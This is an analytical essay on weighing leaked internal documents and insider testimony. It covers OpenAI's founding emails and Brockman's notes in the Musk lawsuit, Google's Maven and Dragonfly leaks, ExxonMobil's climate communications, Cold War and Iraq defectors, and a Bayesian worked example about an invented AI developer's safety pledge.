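Even a company that says little in public writes a great deal internally, and some of it is disclosed. An employee may leak it, a court may order the company to hand it over, or the company may publish it to win an argument. Internal documents are usually franker than public ones because false figures would lead colleagues to make mistakes, and slogans don't impress people who already know the business.

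Internal documents can be false, particularly when the writer wants something. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, once wrote in an email asking for donations to the new laboratory that he had given $100,000 himself. In a deposition (sworn questioning before a trial), he admitted that he had never made that donation, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026).

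Drafts are misleading in a different way, because people thinking aloud write down options they would never choose.

Staff who expect outsiders to read their messages write with that in mind. In his 2024 ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, Judge Amit Mehta wrote that the company had trained its employees not to create "bad" evidence. A company's harmless emails may therefore reflect good legal training. Staff may also move sensitive conversations to phone calls or self-deleting messages, such as the Signal chats of the researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026.

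### Who chose the documents

A leaker who picks the alarming documents leaves out dull ones, replies that dealt with the problem, and anything that would identify them. Leaks are also limited to what the leaker can access, so an engineer can copy a design document but probably not the board's minutes.

A company's opponent in court sees far more, because American courts can make each side hand over relevant documents before a trial. The opponent's lawyers might read 100,000 pages and quote from 20. They leave out whatever helps the company, and they rarely get its confidential legal advice, which may contain its most careful discussion of a risky plan. But the company has the same documents and can publish the rest of a quoted passage, so readers can often compare what each side chose to show.

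A company that releases its own documents has the most choice over what to include, and outsiders can't tell how much it withheld. Often only someone who took part in the original correspondence and kept copies can fill the gaps.

### What "open" meant in 2016

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued the company in early 2024 for abandoning its founding mission. OpenAI (2024) responded in March by publishing some of the founders' early emails, and used one to argue that Musk had never expected the company to give away the designs of AGI. In that email, from January 2016, Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the founders got closer to building AI and that "it's totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup".

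In the main text of its post, OpenAI ended the quotation there with an ellipsis. In the full email, included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sutskever went on to say that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term" for recruitment purposes. So at least one founder saw the openness OpenAI was advertising as partly a way to hire people, which makes its early public statements about openness weaker evidence of what the founders believed.

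OpenAI doesn't seem to have hidden the missing words. The Independent's *OpenAI fight spills out into public as company releases emails* mentioned the point about recruitment and attributed it to the emails on OpenAI's blog. But Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) ended its quotation where OpenAI had, so its readers saw the excerpt OpenAI had chosen.

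Other cuts removed words that would have helped OpenAI. Sutskever had opened the email by arguing that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easier for someone unscrupulous to build the unsafe kind. The main text left this out, though the full email appeared below it. It also quoted Musk's 2015 suggestion that the founders announce a $1 billion funding commitment, but dropped his next sentence, "This is real." With that sentence, Musk's later failure to provide the money would have looked worse. OpenAI may have been cutting for length as much as for advantage.

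The archive also has answers Brockman drafted for a Wired fact-checker in March 2016. He planned to say that giving away research was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Musk approved the wording with a "Yup". OpenAI was therefore willing to say publicly that it might become less open, though Brockman's draft did not mention recruitment. Musk's reply is weaker evidence than it looks, because he sent it five minutes after an email that made several separate claims.

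### Brockman's journal

Musk filed a new suit in federal court in August 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had assured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit while they secretly planned to turn it into a business. Before the trial, his lawyers obtained notes that Brockman had kept in 2017, which they called a diary. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out much of the evidence in a January 2026 order, available as FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

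By 2017 the founders realised they would need far more money than donors were likely to give. On 20 September Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure", and Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk. In notes from the same month, Brockman wrote that this was the only chance "to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

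Brockman's notes for 6 November were worse for OpenAI. He and Sutskever had concluded that "we truly want the b-corp", a company that seeks profit but has a stated public purpose. He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they were running a b-corp three months later, "it was a lie". If they became a b-corp without Musk, he wrote, Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him". OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary 16 months later.

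Musk's lawyers presented the notes as a confession. In January OpenAI responded with *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which printed longer extracts beside the ones in Musk's filing. The most damaging comparison for Musk concerned a call in September 2017. His filing stated that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". According to the call notes, he had asked how to "transition from non-profit" to something essentially philanthropic that was also a b-corp or an ordinary company. In November 2015 he had already suggested to Altman that a standard company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better.

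OpenAI also argued that "committed" had a narrower meaning in the November notes. Musk wanted the founders to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and agreeing not to quit for some time. By this account, Brockman was explaining why it would be wrong to accept those terms, and the founders never did. In the longer extracts, he ranked a b-corp with suitable control first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting to start something new third.

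OpenAI also chose which passages to publish. In its post, the November entry has a gap marked "[...]" just after the line about not being honest with Musk. The post omits the question about $1 billion. It also omits an entry written days after the 6 November meeting under the heading "our plan", in which Brockman wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

Suppose an outsider starts with a 30% probability that by 6 November the founders had decided on a for-profit company and were hiding the decision. The alternative is that they wanted one but had not decided. If the line about not being honest is three times as likely under the first explanation, it raises the estimate to 56%. If the ranked list is only 0.4 times as likely under the first explanation, it alone would lower the starting estimate to 15%. Together they give 34%. These ratios are guesses, and the passages are not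 fully independent because one man wrote both on the same day. But a reader who saw only one side's extract would change the estimate much more than a reader who saw both.

The notes are much better evidence of what Brockman wanted than of what the group had decided. Brockman recorded Sutskever as having "some pref for b-corp" while being content to stay a nonprofit, and Altman as mostly wanting the other two to be happy. Even in the later "our plan" entry, he wrote that "maybe we should flip to a for profit".

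An email from outside the group supports part of Musk's case. After Altman told Microsoft in March 2018 about plans for a commercial venture, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could become a closed business. Scott had no lawsuit to prepare for, so the remark is credible as his honest reaction. But he testified at the trial that he had never spoken to Musk, so he was guessing what donors thought.

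### What the jury decided

In her January order, Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" that he intended to deceive. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said the ruling confirmed there was "substantial evidence" of knowingly false assurances, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Toberoff overstated the ruling. OpenAI had asked the judge to reject the claims without a trial, so she had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk. She was deciding whether a jury could reasonably believe him, and did not say that she believed him herself.

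Her *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) also limited what the jury would see. It excluded the decisions of the California and Delaware attorneys general not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, a law firm's findings on Altman's dismissal in 2023, a Wall Street Journal article about the dismissal, and a former executive's posts from May 2024 about why he had left. Most of this was hearsay, meaning statements by people who would not be in court to answer questions about them. But lawyers could use questions put to the former board member Helen Toner about an article in The Economist, because she had co-written it. An outsider can consider the excluded material, but without the cross-examination that the judge wanted.

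The trial ran from late April to mid-May 2026. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that Brockman answered "No" when asked whether he had ever committed to Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. In closing, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo told the jurors that OpenAI could not win if they didn't believe Altman. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy called Musk the witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates".

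On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The deadlines barred Musk from suing over harm before dates between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim, according to The American Bazaar. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) noted that the verdict form asked the jurors only about those deadlines, so they did not decide whose account of the founders' intentions was true. Musk announced that he would appeal.

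The finding bears on how secret the plan was after 2017. Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet for the for-profit in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk answered neither. Gerrit De Vynck, who covered the trial for The Washington Post, said in Bennett and Holmes's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that Musk claimed to have read only the first page of some documents sent to him. The jury evidently thought he knew enough, or should have known. That is some evidence against long concealment, but almost none about what Brockman and Altman intended when they reassured him in September 2017. De Vynck also expected OpenAI to tell future investors that a judge had "signed off" on its situation, although the judge had ruled only that Musk was too late.

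### Two leaks from Google

Leaks in 2018 exposed two Google projects while the company could still change its mind.

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. When Gizmodo revealed in March 2018 that Google was helping, the company said its technology flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses only". That May, The New York Times and The Intercept obtained emails about the contract. In one from September 2017, Fei-Fei Li, a chief scientist at Google Cloud, urged colleagues to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI" when announcing it. Managers had told staff that the deal was worth $9 million, but emails showed that the sales team expected revenue to grow from $15 million to as much as $250 million a year.

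These emails did not contradict Google's statement about how the Pentagon would use the technology. Li was worried about publicity, but she might have worried even if the work was harmless. The revenue figures contradicted the impression that the project was small, though sales staff have incentives to overestimate. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and days later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in February 2025.

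The second project, Dragonfly, was a censored search engine for China, where Google had closed its search service in 2010. On 1 August 2018 The Intercept reported, based on leaked documents, that the app would block websites and search terms the Chinese government had banned. Google declined to comment on "speculation about future plans". Two weeks later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the company was not close to launching a search product in China. But in July the head of search, Ben Gomes, had told the Dragonfly team that he hoped to launch in six to nine months, according to a transcript The Intercept published that autumn. Both men could have been telling the truth, because any launch needed Beijing's approval. In December Pichai told Congress there were no plans "right now" to launch, and in July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had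 ended the project.

The leaked documents may have described the company's intention accurately even though Google did not launch in China. Employees, politicians and human rights groups attacked the project because of the leak, and Google may have dropped it for that reason. What a company does after such an outcry is therefore poor evidence of what it would have done in private. The money it had already spent and the number of people it had assigned are better evidence of how serious it was before the leak.

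### Counting the gap at ExxonMobil

Embarrassing emails show that private and public messages sometimes differ, but not how often. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes of Harvard tried to measure the difference for one company in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (2017). They examined 187 documents, including 32 internal ones, scientific papers by company researchers, and 36 "advertorials" (paid opinion pieces in The New York Times). ExxonMobil had posted some of the internal documents itself and challenged the public to read them all.

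The researchers recorded whether each document acknowledged that climate change is real and caused by humans, expressed doubt about it, did both, or took no position. They allowed for doubt that was reasonable given the science at the time. Of the documents that took a position, 80% of the internal ones and 83% of the peer-reviewed papers acknowledged human-caused climate change. Only 12% of the advertorials did, while 81% expressed doubt. The researchers concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public.

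ExxonMobil called the study inaccurate and commissioned a critique from Kimberly Neuendorf, a specialist in this kind of text analysis. She argued that the researchers were biased coders and had chosen unrepresentative documents. The company's best objection was that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999. Many of the advertorials came from Mobil, while the early internal research was largely Exxon's, so part of the gap might be a difference between the two companies. In a 2020 addendum, Supran and Oreskes added more advertisements and analysed the companies separately. They concluded that Exxon, Mobil and the merged company had each misled the public.

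Separating the companies answered the strongest criticism, but the researchers still coded the texts themselves. Coders who did not know where each text came from would have been more convincing, although they could easily have recognised the advertorials. The gap of 68 percentage points between internal documents and advertorials is probably too large for coding errors to explain. It shows that the advertorials were a bad guide to what the company's scientists told its managers. The managers could have dismissed the scientists' warnings, so the gap doesn't show what they privately believed.

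### Checking a document

An outsider who finds an interesting internal document should settle five things before giving it much weight:

1. **Whether it is authentic and accurately quoted.** In 1983 the German magazine *Stern* published diaries by Adolf Hitler that were soon exposed as forgeries, although the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper had vouched for them, impressed partly by how many volumes there were. Brockman's notes pass this test, since OpenAI acknowledged that they were real. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk* (2026) quoted him as writing that "it's super clear how we get there", when he had written that it was *not* super clear. KTVU turned his question about reaching $1 billion into a statement that the plan would get him there.
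2. **When the author wrote it.** KTVU dated that entry to August 2017 and the judge dated it to September. If Brockman wrote it during the talks with Musk about a joint for-profit company, he was wondering how much he would earn from a plan that Musk knew about. If he wrote it after reassuring Musk on about 21 September, it looks much worse.
3. **What authority the author had.** Brockman was a co-founder who could help to decide OpenAI's structure. The Google staff who forecast $250 million a year could not decide whether the company would stay in military work.
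4. **Whether anyone adopted the proposal.** Later records of action can settle this, such as a budget, a contract or a new legal entity. OpenAI spent the winter after Brockman's "our plan" entry trying to raise money for the nonprofit, which suggests that the entry was not yet a plan in the ordinary sense.
5. **Whether the full thread is available.** Look for ellipses, missing attachments and replies. The words after OpenAI's ellipsis changed the meaning of Sutskever's email, and anyone could find them. If the rest never comes out, it is safer to assume that the missing part would have helped the side that did not choose the extract, and to move the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

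## Cases in which insiders and public evidence disagreed

Outsiders may never learn for certain what OpenAI's founders intended in 2017. Some older disputes are easier to judge because archives opened, inspectors reached the sites, or other witnesses came forward. In the four cases below, a government insider contradicted what outsiders could see, and intelligence analysts had to decide which to believe.

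### The Soviet germ weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons. A few years later it began building Biopreparat, a large network of laboratories that officials presented as civilian. In 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents.

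Western intelligence services suspected a secret weapons programme. In Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*, the former member of Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff recalls that he and his colleagues were convinced of it by the mid-to-late 1980s, but that academics had cast doubt on the idea. Many people also believed that germ weapons did not work, because the United States had given up its own. Davis says that the American weapons worked very well and that the United States abandoned them for political reasons.

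Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described a programme that had run continuously since the early 1970s and was preparing diseases such as plague for use against whole populations. British analysts believed him and brought in the Americans. By April 1990 the two governments had authorised their ambassadors in Moscow to deliver a formal protest, which the Kremlin rebuffed. The National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes Soviet records showing that the leaders were debating the cover-up among themselves at the time.

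In January 1991 a small British and American team visited four of the sites. Their hosts had plenty of warning, and Davis found everything "squeaky clean". But in one building he saw a steel chamber with heavy dents on the inside of its door. When he asked whether they came from explosive tests, his hosts said the door had fitted badly and workmen had hammered it.

Saxon's *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (The New York Times, 2001) reported that Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's second-in-command, defected to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account. The two men had worked for the same organisation, so they were not fully independent witnesses. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, provided better confirmation when he acknowledged the programme, according to The Times' *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001). The Spectator (1993) reported that by January 1993 Yeltsin had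 also admitted that weapons research caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

Pasechnik was right largely because he described things he had run or seen, at places that other people could visit. He was much less able to explain why Soviet leaders had broken the treaty, since even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about decisions at that level. Davis writes in *Nuclear Blindness* (1999) that Moscow regarded the treaty as worthless because it did not believe the Americans would be foolish enough to give up their weapons. This explanation, which would be a case of mirror-imaging, is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the laboratories.

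### The quarrel between Moscow and Beijing

When the KGB officer Anatoly Golitsyn defected in December 1961, the CIA had already concluded from newspapers, intercepted letters and the recall of Soviet experts that the Soviet Union and China had fallen out. Golitsyn claimed that the two governments were staging the quarrel to mislead the West. In his book *New Lies for Old*, he argues that Albania's break with Moscow in 1961 was a rehearsal for the staged quarrel with China.

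Golitsyn had worked in a section that dealt with counterintelligence in Soviet organisations in China, and he offered several facts in support of his claim:

- Moscow had secretly armed the Chinese Communists in the late 1940s while publicly denying it, so the two parties had deceived the West together before.
- The KGB was still giving China secret Western documents in 1959 and 1960, including State Department assessments of the quarrel itself.
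- A friend of his who advised on guarding China's nuclear sites was still there in November 1961, more than a year after Moscow had reportedly withdrawn its economic and technical experts.
- The Soviet party had briefed its members confidentially on its break with Yugoslavia in 1948, but he received no such briefing about Albania.

All of this could also have happened in a real quarrel. Governments that are falling out often keep some ties, and the KGB had its own reasons to leave advisers in place. Such facts could prove little. The missing briefing, for example, would be weak evidence of a hoax even if Golitsyn had a 90% chance of hearing nothing if the dispute was staged and a 50% chance if it was real but recent. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.8, which would raise a 2% suspicion of a hoax to about 3.5%.

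Golitsyn also had an explanation for any evidence against him. He argued that hostile articles in the Soviet and Albanian press were staged for Western analysts, since few people in either country could read the other's newspapers. But he took declarations of friendship at face value. Someone who reasons this way can dismiss almost any quarrel as staged.

Most CIA analysts kept to their conclusion. According to Ford, most of those who accepted Golitsyn's claim worked on the counterintelligence staff, whose chief, James Angleton, he had convinced. That staff's job was to look for deception. The suspicion also predated Golitsyn's defection. In December 1959 the CIA's Richard Bissell assured the National Security Council that the Sino-Soviet strains were not "a fabrication", and the following August Vice President Nixon asked whether the agency was completely sure.

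In 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops killed one another in border fighting. Nixon, by then president, exploited the split by improving relations with Beijing, which two governments conspiring against America would hardly have wanted. Golitsyn was wrong because he inferred, from what he had seen in the KGB, a plan that only the leaders of several countries could have known about. He did not claim to have attended a meeting where anyone agreed to it.

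### Two Iraqi insiders

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its long-range missiles. It repeatedly hid things from UN inspectors and could not document what it claimed to have destroyed. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan in August 1995.

UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), the inspectors' record of a three-hour interview with Kamel in Amman, has him saying that "all weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed". He said he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself. He also said that Iraq had kept blueprints and hidden two missile launchers as a "first step to return to production". By his account, then, Iraq had no stockpile but intended to rebuild one.

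The inspectors had some reason to trust Kamel. They showed him part of a document, supposedly from one of his subordinates, that they had already decided was fake, and he called it a forgery and pointed out mistakes in it. They also had reasons to doubt him. He first said that the biological weapons were destroyed after inspections began, then that they were destroyed before the inspectors arrived. He also denied that Iraq had started a crash project in 1990 to build a nuclear bomb, although the Iraqi government had admitted it. As head of the weapons industries, he had an obvious motive to deny it.

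Rolf Ekeus, the chief inspector, told the BBC he had not believed Kamel about the stockpiles. Iraq had never proved it had destroyed many of its biological weapons, and the inspectors could not account for stocks of the material used to grow bacteria. The public did not learn what Kamel had said until Newsweek reported it in early 2003, weeks before the American-led invasion. According to Democracy Now!, a CIA spokesman called the report "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue".

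Ekeus's argument from missing records was reasonable but weaker than it seemed. Iraq had destroyed weapons in secret, so records were likely to be missing whether or not any weapons remained. If the chance of missing records was 100% if Iraq still had weapons and 80% if it did not, their absence would raise a 50% estimate that weapons remained to only 56%. Kamel's statement that the weapons were gone should have counted for more, because an exile who wanted foreign help against Saddam had every reason to exaggerate the danger. If he was six times as likely to say this when it was true as when it was false, the estimate would fall to about 17%.

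The other insider was Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, known to intelligence agencies as Curveball, a chemical engineer who reached Germany in 1999 and asked for asylum. He told the Germans that Iraq was making germ weapons in laboratories mounted on lorries, and that he had been present at a 1998 accident that killed 12 technicians. The Germans gave the Americans reports of what he said but would not let them question him. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the story to the UN Security Council as an eyewitness account.

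Inspectors had returned to Iraq the previous November. Days after Powell's speech, they visited the site that Curveball had described and found no sign of germ weapons. A wall stood where he had said the lorries drove in and out. American analysts had already noticed the wall in satellite images, but had suspected that Iraq put it there to deceive them.

American investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion concluded in 2004 that it had destroyed its stocks of chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s, and that Saddam hoped to rebuild some of his programmes once sanctions ended. Kamel had been largely right on both points. The investigators found no mobile weapons laboratories. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports that year, after its officers had finally been able to question him. They also learned that he had lost his job at the site in 1995, three years before the accident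 he claimed to have witnessed. In 2011 he told The Guardian that he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam.

Kamel had genuine access, but his claim that no weapons were left was almost impossible to prove and unwelcome to governments that already believed Iraq was hiding them. Curveball's story was much easier to check, but the governments that relied on it wanted it to be true, and analysts explained away the checks that contradicted it.

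### The war scare of 1983

In 1983 Soviet officials and newspapers accused President Reagan of madness and said America wanted to be able to win a nuclear war by striking first. American analysts mostly took this for propaganda, because Moscow was trying to turn Western Europeans against new American missiles. That November NATO held Able Archer 83, a yearly exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons.

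Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, told his handlers that the fear in Moscow of a surprise attack was real. The KGB had ordered its stations to look for preparations for one, in a programme known by its Russian initials as RYaN. It planned to watch for signs such as unusually full government car parks, blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock. Gordievsky later said that KGB headquarters had suspected that NATO's 1983 exercise Able Archer might be cover for a real attack.

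British diplomats took the warnings seriously and raised them in Washington. But *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, quotes an American official who had briefed the State Department sceptically in order to "discourage the British". In a joint estimate in May 1984, the American intelligence agencies firmly concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict", though they conceded that they knew too little about how those leaders thought.

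The following month the CIA's director, William Casey, sent Reagan a memo suggesting the opposite. It listed sacrifices the Soviet Union had made: the army had stopped helping with the harvest, commanders had delayed troop rotations, and tractor factories had begun making tanks. Casey argued that these sacrifices made the expressions of fear more credible. The memo surprised Reagan. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, doubted that Moscow could fear an American first strike, because he knew how preposterous the idea was. In August the agencies repeated their May conclusion in almost the same words.

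The balance of opinion shifted after Gordievsky escaped to Britain in July 1985 and gave a fuller account, supported by documents. Some officials suspected that Moscow had planted its secret instructions for the West to find. An estimate that month rejected the idea, partly because the KGB could not have controlled when or how they leaked. From 1987 other sources described a KGB computer model meant to warn when America was strong enough to attack. By 1988 the agencies accepted these reports, but only in an annex that few people had access to.

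After studying hundreds of documents and conducting more than 75 interviews, the Advisory Board concluded that Soviet leaders had genuinely believed the chances of an American first strike were growing. It also found that the 1984 estimates had been overconfident. Its main criticism was that analysts had not set out each plausible explanation, with its probability and the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose they had put only a 10% chance on real fear, but that ignoring real fear would have done 20 times as much harm as taking propaganda too seriously. The expected harm would be 0.1 × 20, or 2, for dismissing the fear and 0.9 × 1, or 0.9, for taking it seriously. On those numbers, Washington should have acted as though the fear might be real, even if analysts thought it probably wasn't.

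Using the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies, the historian Simon Miles disputes the most dramatic version of the story in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). In that version, Soviet leaders came close to launching a nuclear strike during the Able Archer exercise. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the central decisions about RYaN had not yet been made. The programme did not have a final list of indicators until 1986. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign spies, called it a "burdensome waste of time". In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, who later led the Soviet Union, said privately that America was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war".

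Miles also traced the source of the claim about the exercise. The four main accounts, published between 1988 and 1995, all rest on Gordievsky's memory, and none of the KGB documents he brought out connects RYaN with Able Archer. This is circular reporting, in which several reports look independent but come from one source. Gordievsky later said that Soviet intelligence professionals had not taken the warning system seriously.

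The dispute has continued. Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed* (2017) printed a reply to another sceptic, Gordon Barrass. The reply pointed out that NATO troops had practised nuclear-release procedures in the field, so the exercise was more than headquarters staff passing messages. According to History News Network, the writers Nate Jones and David Hoffman declared that the scare had been real after the US government published more documents in 2021.

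Each side has a gap in its evidence. The KGB's archives remain closed, and its allies may not have known what the Soviet leadership feared. The best evidence for alarm during the exercise itself doesn't depend on Gordievsky. American intelligence detected that Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland had gone on heightened alert. But commanders can raise an alert as a precaution without expecting an attack.

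Much of the disagreement comes from treating a general Soviet fear of attack and a belief that attack was imminent as the same thing. Gordievsky was a good witness to what the KGB asked of its London station, and the documents and the costly preparations support his report of a general fear. He was far from the Politburo, so his account is much weaker evidence that its members expected an attack that particular week. The 1984 estimate gave too little weight to the general fear, but it may have been right that Soviet leaders did not think war was imminent.

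### How far the cases can guide a reader

| Insider | What outsiders could see | What the insider claimed | Whom analysts believed | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasechnik, 1989 | A signed treaty and civilian laboratories | A vast secret germ weapons programme | The insider | Confirmed the claim |
| Golitsyn, from 1961 | An open quarrel | The quarrel was staged | Mostly the public evidence | Contradicted the claim |
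| Kamel, 1995 | Concealment and missing records | Iraq had destroyed its weapons but kept plans | The public evidence | Largely confirmed the claim |
| Curveball, from 1999 | Inspectors found no mobile laboratories | Iraq made germ weapons on lorries | The insider | Contradicted the claim |
| Gordievsky, 1983–85 | Propaganda and a routine exercise | Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack | First the public evidence, later the insider | Supported a general fear; historians dispute whether it was acute |

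These four cases can suggest which questions to ask about the next insider, but they can't show how often insiders are right. Three insiders in the table were at least partly right and two were wrong, but the cases are here because they are famous and instructive, and because enough evidence came out later to judge them. Nobody has counted the defectors who told dull truths or small lies.

An insider's direct access made their testimony more useful if someone had verified that access. Pasechnik and Kamel had held senior posts that other people could confirm. Curveball claimed to have been an eyewitness, but the Americans who relied on him could not question him until after the war. An employment record would have been better evidence of whether he had the access he claimed than more detail from him.

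Claims of fact held up better than claims about strategy, mainly because people could check them. Much of what Golitsyn said about KGB advisers may well have been accurate, but the grand plan he inferred from it was false. Curveball made only claims of fact, and they were false too, but an inspector could look at the wall to check. Former OpenAI employee David Robinson's account of how staff stopped a training run by hand is also a claim of fact. If he had claimed instead that OpenAI's proposals for limits on AI were a ruse agreed among the leading companies, he would have needed to be present when they agreed to it.

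Independent checks help only if they can change the listener's mind. Analysts had evidence against Curveball before the war but reinterpreted it as Iraqi deception. Golitsyn likewise treated Chinese and Albanian newspapers as deception. One safeguard is to write down, before an inspection, what inspectors should find if the insider is wrong. An analyst who had written "a wall across the entrance" would have found it harder to dismiss the wall as deception.

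Whether the listener wanted the answer is the hardest of these to judge. Curveball and Golitsyn told some of their listeners what those listeners already believed, and both were wrong. Kamel and Gordievsky contradicted the prevailing view in Washington, and both were at least partly right. But Davis and his colleagues were already convinced of the Soviet programme when Pasechnik confirmed it, so a welcome account can be true. People also remember unwelcome warnings that proved correct and forget the many that did not. A listener's wishes are not evidence of whether the insider is telling the truth, but they do affect how carefully anyone checks. People should therefore be strictest with testimony that confirms their existing view of AI companies, whether it comes from a whistleblower or from an employee who says that all is well.

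## Combining the sources into a judgement

An outsider who has graded a company's pledges, contracts and staff accounts still has to decide what they show together. It is safer to score each item separately and multiply the scores than to read until one explanation feels right. Most people do the latter, and they usually give the most memorable item too much weight.

Start with the odds that a hypothesis is true before looking at the evidence, and multiply them by the likelihood ratio of each independent piece:

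posterior odds = prior odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3 ...

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves. Odds of 0.25 are 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20%.

In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick describes trials of this rule with CIA analysts, in which he took part. The analysts set the starting odds that a war was coming, then gave only a likelihood ratio for each new report, and a computer updated the odds. Zlotnick argued that an analyst working this way has no earlier conclusion to defend. He also cited research suggesting that people judge single pieces of evidence better than a whole body of it.

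Bayes' rule does not correct an analyst's misjudgements of individual pieces of evidence. According to *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, the CIA's most complex trial of the method, on the Middle East, gave less satisfying results than two others.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose we want to predict whether a developer will, within the next twelve months, delay a more capable model because the model crossed the developer's own safety threshold, while a close rival carries on. "Delay" here means holding back training or release for at least 30 days, with the reason confirmed by the company or an outside evaluator. The company and all the numbers below are invented, but the evidence resembles what outsiders have on the leading developers.

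The starting figure for the chance of a delay is 20%, or odds of 0.25. It multiplies an assumed 50% chance that a model crosses the threshold within the year by a 40% chance of a delay if one does. The 40% comes from the rough record of how often AI companies have kept burdensome promises.

The company has publicly pledged to delay any model that crosses the threshold. The 40% already comes from companies that made promises, so only the pledge's unusual features, a named threshold and the board's approval, should count as further evidence. If 65% of the companies that would delay publish a pledge this specific, and 50% of the others do, the likelihood ratio is 1.3.

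A year later the company revised its policy to let it go ahead if a rival is about to release a similar model, which is the situation the question covers. A company that meant to delay regardless would have had less reason to put up with the criticism of this change, though cautious lawyers might have insisted on an exception anyway. If 40% of the companies that would delay add such an exception, and 80% of the others do, the likelihood ratio for delay is 0.5.

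A former employee says the leaders think nobody else will act responsibly if they fall behind, much as Coxon said of Anthropic. The employee is inferring the leaders' motives, and worried employees are more likely to talk than contented ones, so outsiders would sometimes hear this claim even about a company that would delay. If the chance of hearing it is 35% for such a company and 50% for one that would not delay, the likelihood ratio is 0.7.

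Finally, the company has signed contracts for much more computing power. Perhaps 90% of the companies that would not delay do this, and 72% of those that would, since a delay would leave expensive chips idle. The ratio is 0.8, which is close to 1 partly because extra computing power also makes the company more likely to build a model that crosses the threshold, and it can only delay if it builds one.

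| Evidence | Ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | | 0.25 | 20% |
| Public pledge | 1.3 | 0.325 | 25% |
| Exceptions in the revised policy | 0.5 | 0.163 | 14% |
| Insider account | 0.7 | 0.114 | 10% |
| Compute contracts | 0.8 | 0.091 | 8% |

If the chance of crossing the threshold is still 50%, an overall estimate of 8% implies that the company would delay about one time in six after crossing it. An analyst who finds that too low should work out which ratio lowers the estimate too much before changing the total. The starting figure for Anthropic would have to be higher, because it has already held back a release when its misuse classifiers fell short of its own standard.

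### How much the answer depends on each number

None of these figures is known to within a few points, so the analyst should vary them one at a time and see how the judgement changes.

| Input | Value used | Plausible range | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | 20% | 10% to 40% | 4% to 20% |
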